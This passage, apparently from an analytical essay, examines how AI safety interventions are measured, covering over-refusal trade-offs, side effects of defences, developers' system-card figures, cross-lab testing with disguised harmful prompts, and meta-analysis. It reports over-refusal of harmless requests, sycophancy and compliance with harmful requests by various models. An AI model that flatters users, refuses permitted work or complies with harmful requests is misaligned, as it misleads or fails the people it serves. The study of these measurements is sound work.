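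These results don't contradict Plaut's, because the two studies define safety differently. An agent that asks for the missing dose is both careful and fairly helpful, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove this habit than to remove refusals, which usually score nothing for helpfulness. The studies also used different kinds and amounts of later training, so neither gives a general rate at which safety wears off.

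A developer can counter the loss of safety caused by further training. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it refused over 95% of harmful requests. An intervention that weakens with further training may be acceptable if the model's weights are private and the developer repairs and retests it after each round. If the weights are public, other people can also train the model, and the developer can't make them do the same.

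### The cost in useful answers

A program that refused half of all requests at random would halve any model's harmful-output rate, but it would also refuse half of all harmless requests. A useful intervention must do better than this, and we can't tell from the harmful-output rate alone whether it does.

Many interventions have a setting that reduces harmful outputs at the expense of more over-refusals, or the reverse. For an input classifier, this setting is the cut-off score above which the system blocks a request. A lower cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If a team tries every cut-off and plots the harmful-output rate against the over-refusal rate, the points form an operating curve. A better intervention has a lower curve, with fewer harmful outputs at the same over-refusal rate.

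Testing each intervention at a single setting usually isn't enough to rank them. Suppose A allows 10% harmful outputs and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while B allows 4% and refuses 10%. If A were made strict enough to refuse 10% of harmless requests too, it might allow 3% harmful outputs, which is better than B, or 6%, which is worse. The ranking can also change with the refusal rate, so that A is better for an operator who tolerates few refusals and B for one who tolerates many. Results from one setting of each intervention show which is better only at those settings, and only if one is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

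Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, give a worked case. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a question set by the developer, here whether a text is harmful. They placed it in front of a small language model and tested two arrangements:

- The single gate blocks every prompt with a score of at least 0.50.
- The two-stage filter blocks prompts that score at least 0.90 and passes those below 0.30. For the rest, the language model writes a response and Jev checks that instead.

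The single gate and the two-stage filter are practically tied on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench. The unfiltered model answered 67.1% of them, while the single gate let through 0.4% and the two-stage filter 0.6%, a difference of one request. But the single gate refused 10.8% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 4.0% for the two-stage filter. The single gate also let through fewer of another 200 harmful prompts that are harder to tell from harmless ones, 7.5% compared with 18.5%.

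The next table combines both sets of harmful prompts and adds settings that Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose afterwards so that both arrangements would over-refuse at the same rate.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single gate, cut-off 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Two-stage filter, original settings | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Single gate, cut-off 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
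| Two-stage filter, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% |

With the original settings, neither the two-stage filter nor the single gate is better overall. The two-stage filter refuses fewer prompts, but raising the single gate's cut-off gives it the same 4.0% refusal rate, and it then answers fewer harmful prompts than the two-stage filter. Retuning the two-stage filter puts it ahead again by about five prompts in 720.

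Even the two-stage filter's small lead may be an accident of tuning. The filter has three cut-offs to adjust and the single gate has one, so the filter can fit the quirks of a particular set of prompts more closely. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose settings on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both arrangements answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, exceeding the 10% limit set for refusals. The test had only about 100 harmless prompts, so the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 8.5% to 22%, and the excess may be due to chance.

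This study counts a response as "answered" if it got through without a listed refusal phrase, whether or not it was harmful. In a random sample of 40 such responses from the unfiltered model, a human reader judged 34 harmful. The harmless prompts were deliberately written to sound dangerous, so a filter that refuses a tenth of them would probably refuse far fewer ordinary requests.

### Comparing at the same over-refusal rate

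To compare two classifiers fairly, a team decides what over-refusal rate it can accept. It tunes each classifier to that rate on one set of prompts, then compares their harmful-output rates on another set, checking that the over-refusal rates still match there. The harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal should resemble what real users will ask, which for a hospital's chatbot includes many questions about overdoses and infections.

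The acceptable rate depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share π of requests is harmful, the number of extra refusals for each extra harmful answer prevented is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,(b_1-b_2)}{\pi\,(a_2-a_1)}$$

where a is the share of harmful requests answered, b is the share of harmless requests refused, and arrangement 1 is the stricter one. Take the original settings of the single gate and the two-stage filter. If half of all requests were harmful, choosing the single gate would cost about two extra refusals per harmful answer prevented. If one request in 100 were harmful, it would cost about 211. The filters and their error rates are the same in both cases, but an operator could reasonably choose differently.

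Matching is harder for interventions without a cut-off. A team can vary the strength of preference tuning, or the mix of harmful and harmless examples, but each point on the curve requires another training run. For a data filter, each point requires another pretraining run. A team can avoid this retraining by putting the same adjustable classifier in front of both models and tuning it until the two systems refuse equally often. This compares the interventions as parts of a system, which may be what the developer needs to know.

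Over-refusal is also too narrow a measure for data filters, since a filtered model may answer harmless questions wrongly instead of refusing them. To count those wrong answers too, the team has to measure the share of harmless requests that don't get a useful answer.

Training can move a model along the trade-off between safety and helpfulness without improving that trade-off, as happened with Plaut's agents. Across all the training configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness fell near one downward line, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once gave another point near the line. An agent can get full marks for both by gathering information before acting, and the training data included examples of this. However, the data for the combined goal were scarce, and another training method might have produced that behaviour. Reporting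 only the safety gain would have made movement along the line look like progress.

The other test conditions should also match the intended use. For a model with public weights, the team should compare both interventions after the further training users are likely to do. If the product has web search, the team should test with search on. O'Brien's filter and circuit breaking would probably rank differently under these two conditions.

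### Effects on other risks

Two interventions with the same operating curve can still differ in risks that neither axis measures. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 models, each defended against one of three kinds of risk: harmful content, unfair bias or leaks of private information. They trained 18 of the models by applying six defences to three base models, and took the other 14 from the developers of the defences. They compared each model with its undefended version on the other two kinds of risk.

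The nine measures included compliance with illegal requests, agreement with stereotypes and disclosure of memorised email addresses. Each model ran five times on the same prompts, and the team called a change significant if a paired test gave p below 0.05. They excluded comparisons where both the baseline risk and the change were tiny. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a significant change.

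| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained by the team | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |

Some defences against one harm cause large increases in another. After a defence meant to make Llama 3.2 1B forget private data, the model failed to refuse 50% of harmful instructions, up from 37%. A developer who measured only privacy would have missed this increase.

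Whether a team finds a side effect can also depend on how it tests for one. Adding a safety defence to a Mistral model didn't change how it responded to direct requests for private information, but the model revealed 60% more memorised email addresses when testers tried to extract them.

Among the models the team trained for the paper, defences against bias raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while defences against harmful content raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. Some of those reductions may be extra refusals, since several measures count a refusal as safe. Refusal of harmless requests is one of the nine measures, but the team grouped it with harmful content, so the counts leave out any over-refusal that defences against harmful content cause.

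Statistical significance is also limited evidence here, because the five runs differ only in the random choice of tokens. The test doesn't account for chance in the choice of prompts or in training. In one comparison, a relative rise of 3.75% in leaked addresses counts as significant. A defence's effect also depends on the base model. The same safety defence made one model's privacy judgements 28% worse by the paper's measure but improved those of the other two.

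To check whether any extra training would have had the same effect, Meng and colleagues took four cases where a risk had risen under the defence and trained the base models on school maths instead, with a similar amount of training. The risk fell in two cases and rose about a third as much as under the defence in the other two. The defence therefore seems responsible for most of the increase in these four cases, but they were selected.

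The side effects may also be partly avoidable. In the Llama example, keeping the weights of 83 internal units fixed during the defence training reduced the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse from 50% to 42%, and the defence still met its privacy target. The study covers only changes inside the model, not system prompts or input filters.

### Costs that fall on different people

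One objection to weighting all these effects and adding them up is that they have no common scale. A fraud victim benefits when a chatbot refuses a scammer. Over-refusal may harm a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose, and a privacy leak may harm someone who has never used the chatbot. Subtracting the nurse's loss from the victim's gain requires a moral judgement about how much each of them matters, and that judgement isn't visible in the total. The measurements don't share a unit either. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across their nine measures, and converting them to percentage changes doesn't help, because a 10% rise in agreement with stereotypes isn't equal to a 10% rise in leaked addresses.

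The objection is right about the single total, but many comparisons are still possible. If one intervention is at least as good on every measure and better on some, it is preferable whatever the weights, as long as the measures cover everyone affected. In other cases, a team can report the trade-off itself, such as "about 211 more refusals for each harmful answer prevented". Readers can then judge whether it is acceptable, and may decide differently for insults and for weapons. An operator can also set a limit for each risk and choose the intervention that reduces harmful outputs most within those limits. The limits are still value judgements, and the people who live with the consequences seldom set them.

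Two interventions with the same average on one measure can still affect groups of users differently. Suppose both refuse 4% of harmless requests overall. One refuses 4% of every group's requests, while the other refuses 2% for most users and 42% for the one user in 20 who asks about medicine or sexual health. A clinic would have good reason to reject the second. Publishing the rate for each group would let the clinic see the difference.

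## What do developers' safety reports show?

Most published figures on the safety of commercial models come from system cards, the reports developers issue on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. A card usually compares the new model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, compares GPT-5 Thinking with o3 and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o.

Two generations of a model can differ in pretraining data, capability, safety training and how the model reasons before it answers. The difference between their harmful-output rates reflects all these changes together, which is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade but doesn't isolate the effect of any one intervention. OpenAI attributes gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity to safe-completion training. This is plausible, since safe completions also reduced harmful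 outputs in the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues. But the two models differ in more than their safety training, so their scores can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training.

### Three reports side by side

Three later reports show how much the measurements vary. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an update to ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a later fast model of the same type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards.

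| | GPT-5 update, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of responses without disallowed content | The same | Share of responses that don't facilitate the requested harm |
| Baseline | The August version of the default model | GPT-5.3 Instant | Several earlier Claude models |
| Prompts | Difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly | The same kind of set, with some categories merged or renamed | Single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
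| Judge | Language models applying OpenAI's policies | Grading against OpenAI's policies | Anthropic's own grading, deliberately strict |
| Uncertainty | None given | Paired significance tests against the baseline | A ± margin for each rate |
| Safeguards outside the model | Not stated | Off | Off, but with results both with and without a system prompt |

Scores on metrics like OpenAI's not_unsafe are close to 1, so large relative changes in harmful output look small. In the attack tests for GPT-5, o3 scored 0.985 on prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.995, and OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par. Their rates of harmful output were 1.5% and 0.5%, a relative reduction of two thirds. OpenAI made a reduction of about that size the headline of its October update.

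Similar-looking scores from two developers can also have different units. OpenAI reports that 91.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages in long conversations about self-harm complied with the company's policies. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, counting a conversation as appropriate only if every response in it was. If each message had an independent 91.3% chance of complying, all ten messages in a ten-message conversation would comply only about 40% of the time. The true figure would be higher because failures cluster in certain conversations, but nobody can rank the two models from these scores.

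### When a test becomes too easy

Before GPT-5, OpenAI published results on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. Its recent models scored almost perfectly, and OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. The GPT-5 system card also gives results on a harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI had introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent. The test conversations resemble real ones, and most have several turns.

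OpenAI had a good reason to switch, but it built the new test around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and choosing prompts this way can favour a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one are tested on the same 1,000 conversations. Each gives harmful responses in 100 of them, but only 50 of these conversations are the same for both models. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would have a harmful-output rate of 100% and the new one 50%. The new model would appear to halve harmful outputs even though the two are equally safe. Collecting failures from many models and adding fresh conversations both reduce this bias.

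Anthropic's tests have changed too. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on an English-only test. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes a rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests with Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt.

The reported rate of harmful responses rose 24-fold, from 0.22% for Opus 4.5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic notes that it routinely updates the tests, so the scores it now reports for earlier models differ from those in the models' own cards. Some of the rise may be real, but measuring how much would require running Opus 4.5 on the current prompts with the current grading.

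Developers run the same tests on their most recent models for each system card, so comparing scores within one card is much more reliable than comparing them between cards. OpenAI also published results on both its old and new tests for GPT-5 and its predecessors, which makes the change of tests easier to follow for that one generation of models.

Publishing the prompts would let outsiders rerun the tests on old models, but the prompts would also end up in training data, making the tests unreliable. Publishing prompts based on users' conversations would also raise privacy problems. Developers could still publish how many prompts each category contains, or how many prompts got a safe response from one model and a harmful response from another.

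### A reduction of 65% to 80%

OpenAI says its October update to GPT-5, intended to improve responses to users in distress, reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update. OpenAI's addendum on the update repeats the claim above a table of test scores, so readers might expect the 65–80% figure to be calculated from those scores.

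None of the four relative reductions in harmful outputs falls between 65% and 80%. On the mental health test, the not_unsafe score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, so the harmful-output rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of 90%. The reduction was 95% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, 47% for conversations about self-harm intent, and 44% for requests for self-harm instructions.

The claim comes from a different measurement, which OpenAI explains in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The post has three kinds of evidence:

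| Evidence | Baseline | Mental health | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real traffic | August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Automated tests | August version of GPT-5 | About 90% | 44% to 61% | About 95% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The reductions in the second row are reductions in failure rates, calculated by subtracting the published scores from 100%. Self-harm has a range because the post and the addendum give different scores. In the post, compliance rises from 77% to 91%, which reduces failures by 61%. But the August model scored 87.4% and 80.5% on the addendum's two self-harm tests, so the post's 77% can't be an average of the two. The post presumably uses different conversations or a different scoring rule.

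The addendum and the post also define a good response differently. In the addendum, a score of 0.926 means 92.6% of responses contained nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The post describes what seems to be the same result as 92% compliance with desired behaviour. A curt reply with no mention of help could fall short of desired behaviour even though it contains nothing disallowed.

Estimates from real traffic are the most relevant but are hard to make, partly because the messages of interest are rare. OpenAI reports that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about eight in 100 flagged messages would actually show these signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to find enough cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

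The two 65% estimates also cover different interventions. OpenAI attributes the mental health estimate to the model update, but the self-harm estimate is the reduction it observed after rolling out "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, the company had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The self-harm estimate may include the effects of some of these changes, and separating them would require a test in which some users got the new model without the other changes.

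When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported early A/B tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users at the same time, normally at random, so the two groups should have similar conversations. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI calls the A/B result preliminary, but its rough agreement with the fixed test is good evidence that the fixed test predicts behaviour in use. For sensitive conversations, the traffic estimates and test scores agree less closely.

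The clinicians' ratings are the only part of the evidence that doesn't depend on an automatic grader. They also show the smallest reductions for mental health and emotional reliance. Much of the gap could come from the baseline, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and not with the August version of GPT-5, which may have been worse than GPT-4o on such conversations.

Clinicians rated 677 responses for mental health, 630 for self-harm and 507 for emotional reliance, but the post includes no rates or confidence intervals for these ratings. If the 677 responses were split evenly between the two models and clinicians rated 40% of GPT-4o's undesired, the 39% reduction would have a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 51%. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. If each rated 30% of responses undesired, they would agree on 58% by chance, and their agreement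 corrected for chance (kappa) would be only 0.31 to 0.45.

All three methods show an improvement in all three areas, so the October model probably handles these conversations better. The size of the improvement depends heavily on who measured it and what they compared the model with.

### "Comparable" to the last model

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor in most categories of the Production Benchmarks. These are the harmful-output rates that follow from the published scores for six of the eight categories, with an asterisk where OpenAI found a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant:

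| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7%* |
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4%* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Hate | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Extremism | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

OpenAI used an exact McNemar's test and calls the new model comparable to the old one wherever the difference wasn't significant. But a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. The 5.1-point rise for sexual content was significant and the 7.7-point rise for hate wasn't, probably because the hate set is smaller or because results changed in both directions on more of its prompts.

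For extremism, the published result limits how many prompts the test set could have contained. GPT-5.3 Instant never failed, so every prompt whose result changed must have changed for the worse. Six such changes would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03, on the exact test, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The published difference was not significant, so there were at most five. Five failures are 5.7% of about 88 prompts, so the set can't have been much larger than that, assuming one response per prompt. A test with so few prompts can easily miss a serious regression.

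Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a gradual change. The rate for sexual content involving minors rose with every release, from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI reports that the last increase, from 15.5% to 19.0%, was not statistically significant. A paired test of GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.1 Instant would be more informative about the trend, and OpenAI has the responses needed to run it.

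These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT users see harmful outputs, because the prompts are unusually hard and OpenAI ran the tests without the product's surrounding safeguards. OpenAI says that an additional safeguard keeps graphic erotic content from reaching users, and that users it believes to be under 18 have further protections. These measures may more than offset the regression, but the card includes no harmful-output rate with them switched on.

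The merged categories cause a smaller problem. OpenAI combined its hate and harassment tests into one and renamed the "violence" test "gore" without changing it. Comparisons within the card are still valid, because the earlier models also have scores in the new categories. But the new hate score and the October addendum's three separate scores for hate and harassment are based on different sets of prompts.

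### A system prompt tested on its own

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a comparison that is closer to an ablation. Anthropic tested each model through its API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with the production system prompt. Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference in results is mostly due to the prompt.

| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Relative reduction | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
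|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses than any other model tested, but on claude.ai it nearly tied with Fable 5 for the fewest. Whether it gives more harmful responses than Fable 5 therefore depends on which product a customer uses. Companies that build on the API have to write their own system prompts, and Anthropic encourages them to include safety instructions.

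The prompt also made Fable 5.1 refuse slightly more harmless requests, raising its over-refusal rate from 0% to 0.34%. If one request in 100 were harmful and the rest resembled Anthropic's harmless test prompts, the prompt would cause about seven extra refusals for every harmful response it prevented.

The table doesn't establish that system prompts work better on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5. The prompts on claude.ai may differ between models, so the rows may measure the effects of different prompts. Fable 5.1 also had more harmful responses to begin with, which left more room for a reduction.

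Strict grading may account for part of Fable 5.1's higher rate. Most of the difference between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request but add related practical details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counts such responses as harmful even when they discourage drug use. Health workers who try to reduce the harm from drugs might well consider some of them good advice.

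The same card reports wider margins of error for long conversations. Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Mythos 5 did so in 54%, each ± 14 points. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, each is based on about 50 conversations, too few to rank the models. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 reached 94% ± 7, an improvement too large to be explained by chance. Anthropic also replaced its test on influence operations, which are campaigns that use fake accounts or hidden sponsors. The new test counts partial help as harmful, so its scores can't be compared with older ones.

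Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model as broadly comparable to Opus 5, with a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests, again mainly because of those about drugs. Anthropic had already described Opus 5 as comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8. As with OpenAI's models, small differences between successive "comparable" models could add up to a noticeable change.

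When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also helped most often with security work that was harmless or could be used for good or harm. This looks like a trade of some safety for more usefulness. The tests left out Anthropic's production safeguards, which may block many of the malicious requests.

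### The model tested and the model in use

ChatGPT's default model was called "GPT-5" both before and after the October update, although its harmful-output rate on the mental health test fell by 65 percentage points. By November, the August scores no longer described the model that most users had.

Baselines can also change between reports, because OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of earlier models rather than the versions at launch. The GPT-5 card has attack tests for gpt-5-main, and the addendum has tests with the same names for the default model as of 15 August, about a week later. For attacks asking for sexual content, the harmful-output rate was 3.3% in the card and 4.6% in the addendum. The rate for the October version was 3.1%, which is a 33% reduction from the addendum's baseline but only 6% from the card's. The baselines could differ because OpenAI changed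 the model that week or changed the test, or because responses vary from run to run.

Anthropic tested the final weights of Fable 5.1, but with a "near-final" version of the system prompt. The prompt reduces harmful responses by about 90% in the single-request test, so a late edit to it could affect harmful responses more than many changes to the model would.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

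In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

One test sent each model 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, and an automatic grader scored how harmful each response was. OpenAI reports the average score for the worst tenth of attempts, where 1 means completely harmless. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on this measure, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grader mistakes.

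The grader tended to mark a response as harmful when a model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing. In one example, a landlord asked for professional-sounding excuses to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader scored this correctly. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, which the grader scored as a failure. These false positives affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

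Grader errors matter much more when the score averages only the worst tenth of responses. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the grader wrongly gives the worst possible score to 5% of its 1,200 responses. All 60 mistakes end up among the worst 120 responses, and the model scores 0.5. With an error rate of 2.5%, it would score 0.75. Two equally harmless models can therefore differ by 0.25 because the grader's error rates on them differ by 2.5 percentage points. Averaging all the responses would give them 0.95 and 0.975.

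OpenAI's correction is credible partly because it favours a competitor. But it is incomplete because OpenAI published no corrected scores, and reviewing apparent failures can't reveal harmful responses that the grader missed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the other models, and the researchers judged that grader errors couldn't explain the difference.

The choice of prompts created a different problem. OpenAI tested how Claude models handled conflicts between the system prompt and the user by replaying messages that people had selected because they made particular OpenAI models fail. The Claude models did very well, which is expected, since the messages targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A search aimed at Claude could have found messages that made it fail.

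*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 without safety training played the user in conversations with each model, about 1,000 of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. A judge can still favour responses that resemble its own, and Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models under test.

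GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were about equally cautious. But o3 scored high for needless refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. They also weren't aiming for precise comparisons between the companies' models, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about its half of the evaluation.

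The two companies used different prompts, judges and kinds of conversation, and both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. Together, their results are stronger evidence than either company's alone, but they don't show why o3 is safer. OpenAI sees them as a sign that reasoning before answering helps, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a better test of reasoning's effect. In one of OpenAI's attack scenarios, the Claude models did better with reasoning off.

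### Running the same tests on every model

Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving several generations of models from different companies the same tasks, as Li and colleagues did with their simulated workplace tasks. But a difference between two generations still combines the effects of everything the developer changed. Only developers can test a single change to the training of a closed model, and they don't always publish the comparison that would isolate a safeguard. Grok 4's card, for instance, includes no harmful-output rate for the model without the refusal policy in its system prompt.

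In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi proposes that every lab should run all the tests that any lab runs. This would produce scores on the same prompts with the same judges, but each score would still be for a whole product rather than a single intervention. OpenAI also wants more standardised tests, and sees a role for independent evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Labs that exchange prompts have to trust one another not to train on them. An outside evaluator could keep the prompts secret from all the labs.

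## Can results from different studies be pooled?

Until someone runs the same tests on every model, readers have to rely on separate studies, each with its own models, prompts and judge. Medical researchers have the same problem with drug trials, and often combine them by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the effects found in separate studies. Combining many small studies gives a more precise estimate than any one of them, and can show whether studies that seem to conflict really do. The standard guide is a handbook for people who review medical evidence, published by Cochrane, a network of health researchers. Its statistics chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), opens with a section called "Do not start here!", because a reviewer first has to decide which studies belong together.

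### Averaging the effects

The analyst first expresses every study's result in the same measure. For harmful outputs, this is normally the odds ratio or the risk ratio, because relative measures tend to vary less between studies than percentage-point differences. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, so 0 means no effect and a negative number means fewer harmful outputs.

If study i has the estimate yᵢ with standard error SEᵢ, the usual weight is the inverse of its variance:

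$$w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}, \qquad \hat y = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad SE(\hat y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}$$

A fixed-effect meta-analysis averages the results of different studies, weighting each study by one divided by its squared standard error. A study with a standard error of 0.25 gets a weight of 16, and one with a standard error of 0.5 gets a weight of 4. These weights make the average as precise as possible. Researchers normally interpret this method as assuming that all the studies estimate one true effect.

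The three studies below each have a standard error of 0.25. The last column shows how a model's harmful-output rate would change from a starting value of 40% under each odds ratio.

| | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | Rate after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | −0.5 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Study B | −1.5 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Study C | −3.0 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Pooled | −1.67 | 0.19 | 11% |

The pooled odds ratio has a narrow 95% interval, 0.14 to 0.25, but the three studies' own intervals don't overlap, so the studies probably didn't measure the same effect.

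### When the studies disagree

Cochran's Q measures the disagreement. It adds up the squared distances of the studies from the pooled estimate, multiplied by their weights:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (y_i - \hat y)^2$$

If k studies share one true effect, Q should be around k − 1, its degrees of freedom. Here it is 50.7 on 2 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value that large about once in a hundred billion tries. Two further figures follow from Q:

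$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}$$

An estimated 96% of the variation between results comes from real differences rather than sampling error (I² = 96%). The true log odds ratios have an estimated between-study variance (τ²) of 1.52, or a standard deviation (τ) of about 1.23.

I² depends on how precise the studies are as well as on how much effects vary, so it doesn't measure the variation itself, though people often read it that way. If the same three estimates each had a standard error of 1, Q would be 3.2 and I² only 37%. With millions of responses per study, I² would be close to 100% even for trivial differences. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* explains that only the standard deviation and the prediction interval (below) directly describe how much effects vary. I² is also very uncertain when there are few studies, according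 to Cochrane training slides.

A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effects to differ between studies and treats them as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). In the example, the average stays the same because the studies are equally precise, but its interval widens to 0.05–0.78. Adding τ² also makes the weights more equal. In a Cochrane example on inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise study has 4.4 times the weight of the least precise under fixed effects and 3.2 times under random effects. With a τ² of 1.52, the weights are almost equal, and quadrupling the number of prompts in a study would hardly change its weight.

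The interval of 0.05 to 0.78 is for the average effect. To predict the true effect in a new study, the analyst needs a prediction interval:

$$\hat y \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE(\hat y)^2}$$

With the usual 1.96 for t, the prediction interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.01 to 3.1. If a model starts with 40% harmful outputs, the next intervention could lower that rate to less than 1% or raise it to 68%. Even this interval is too narrow, because using 1.96 assumes that τ² is known. A common correction replaces 1.96 with 12.7 when there are only three studies, which widens the interval to cover nearly every plausible odds ratio.

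How useful the average is depends on what the three studies tested. If they applied one tuning recipe to three models, 0.19 is a reasonable summary of how the recipe has done so far, but the prediction interval is a reason for a developer with a fourth model to test the recipe before relying on it. If they tested a prompt, a tuning method and a filter, the average doesn't describe the effect of any one of them. Someone choosing among the three would do better to compare the separate results and check whether C's lead comes from the intervention or from how its team tested it.

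The pooled odds ratio averages over different versions of the treatment, so it depends on the mix of versions studied. Adding two more studies like A would raise it from 0.19 to 0.30.

### What reviewers have managed so far

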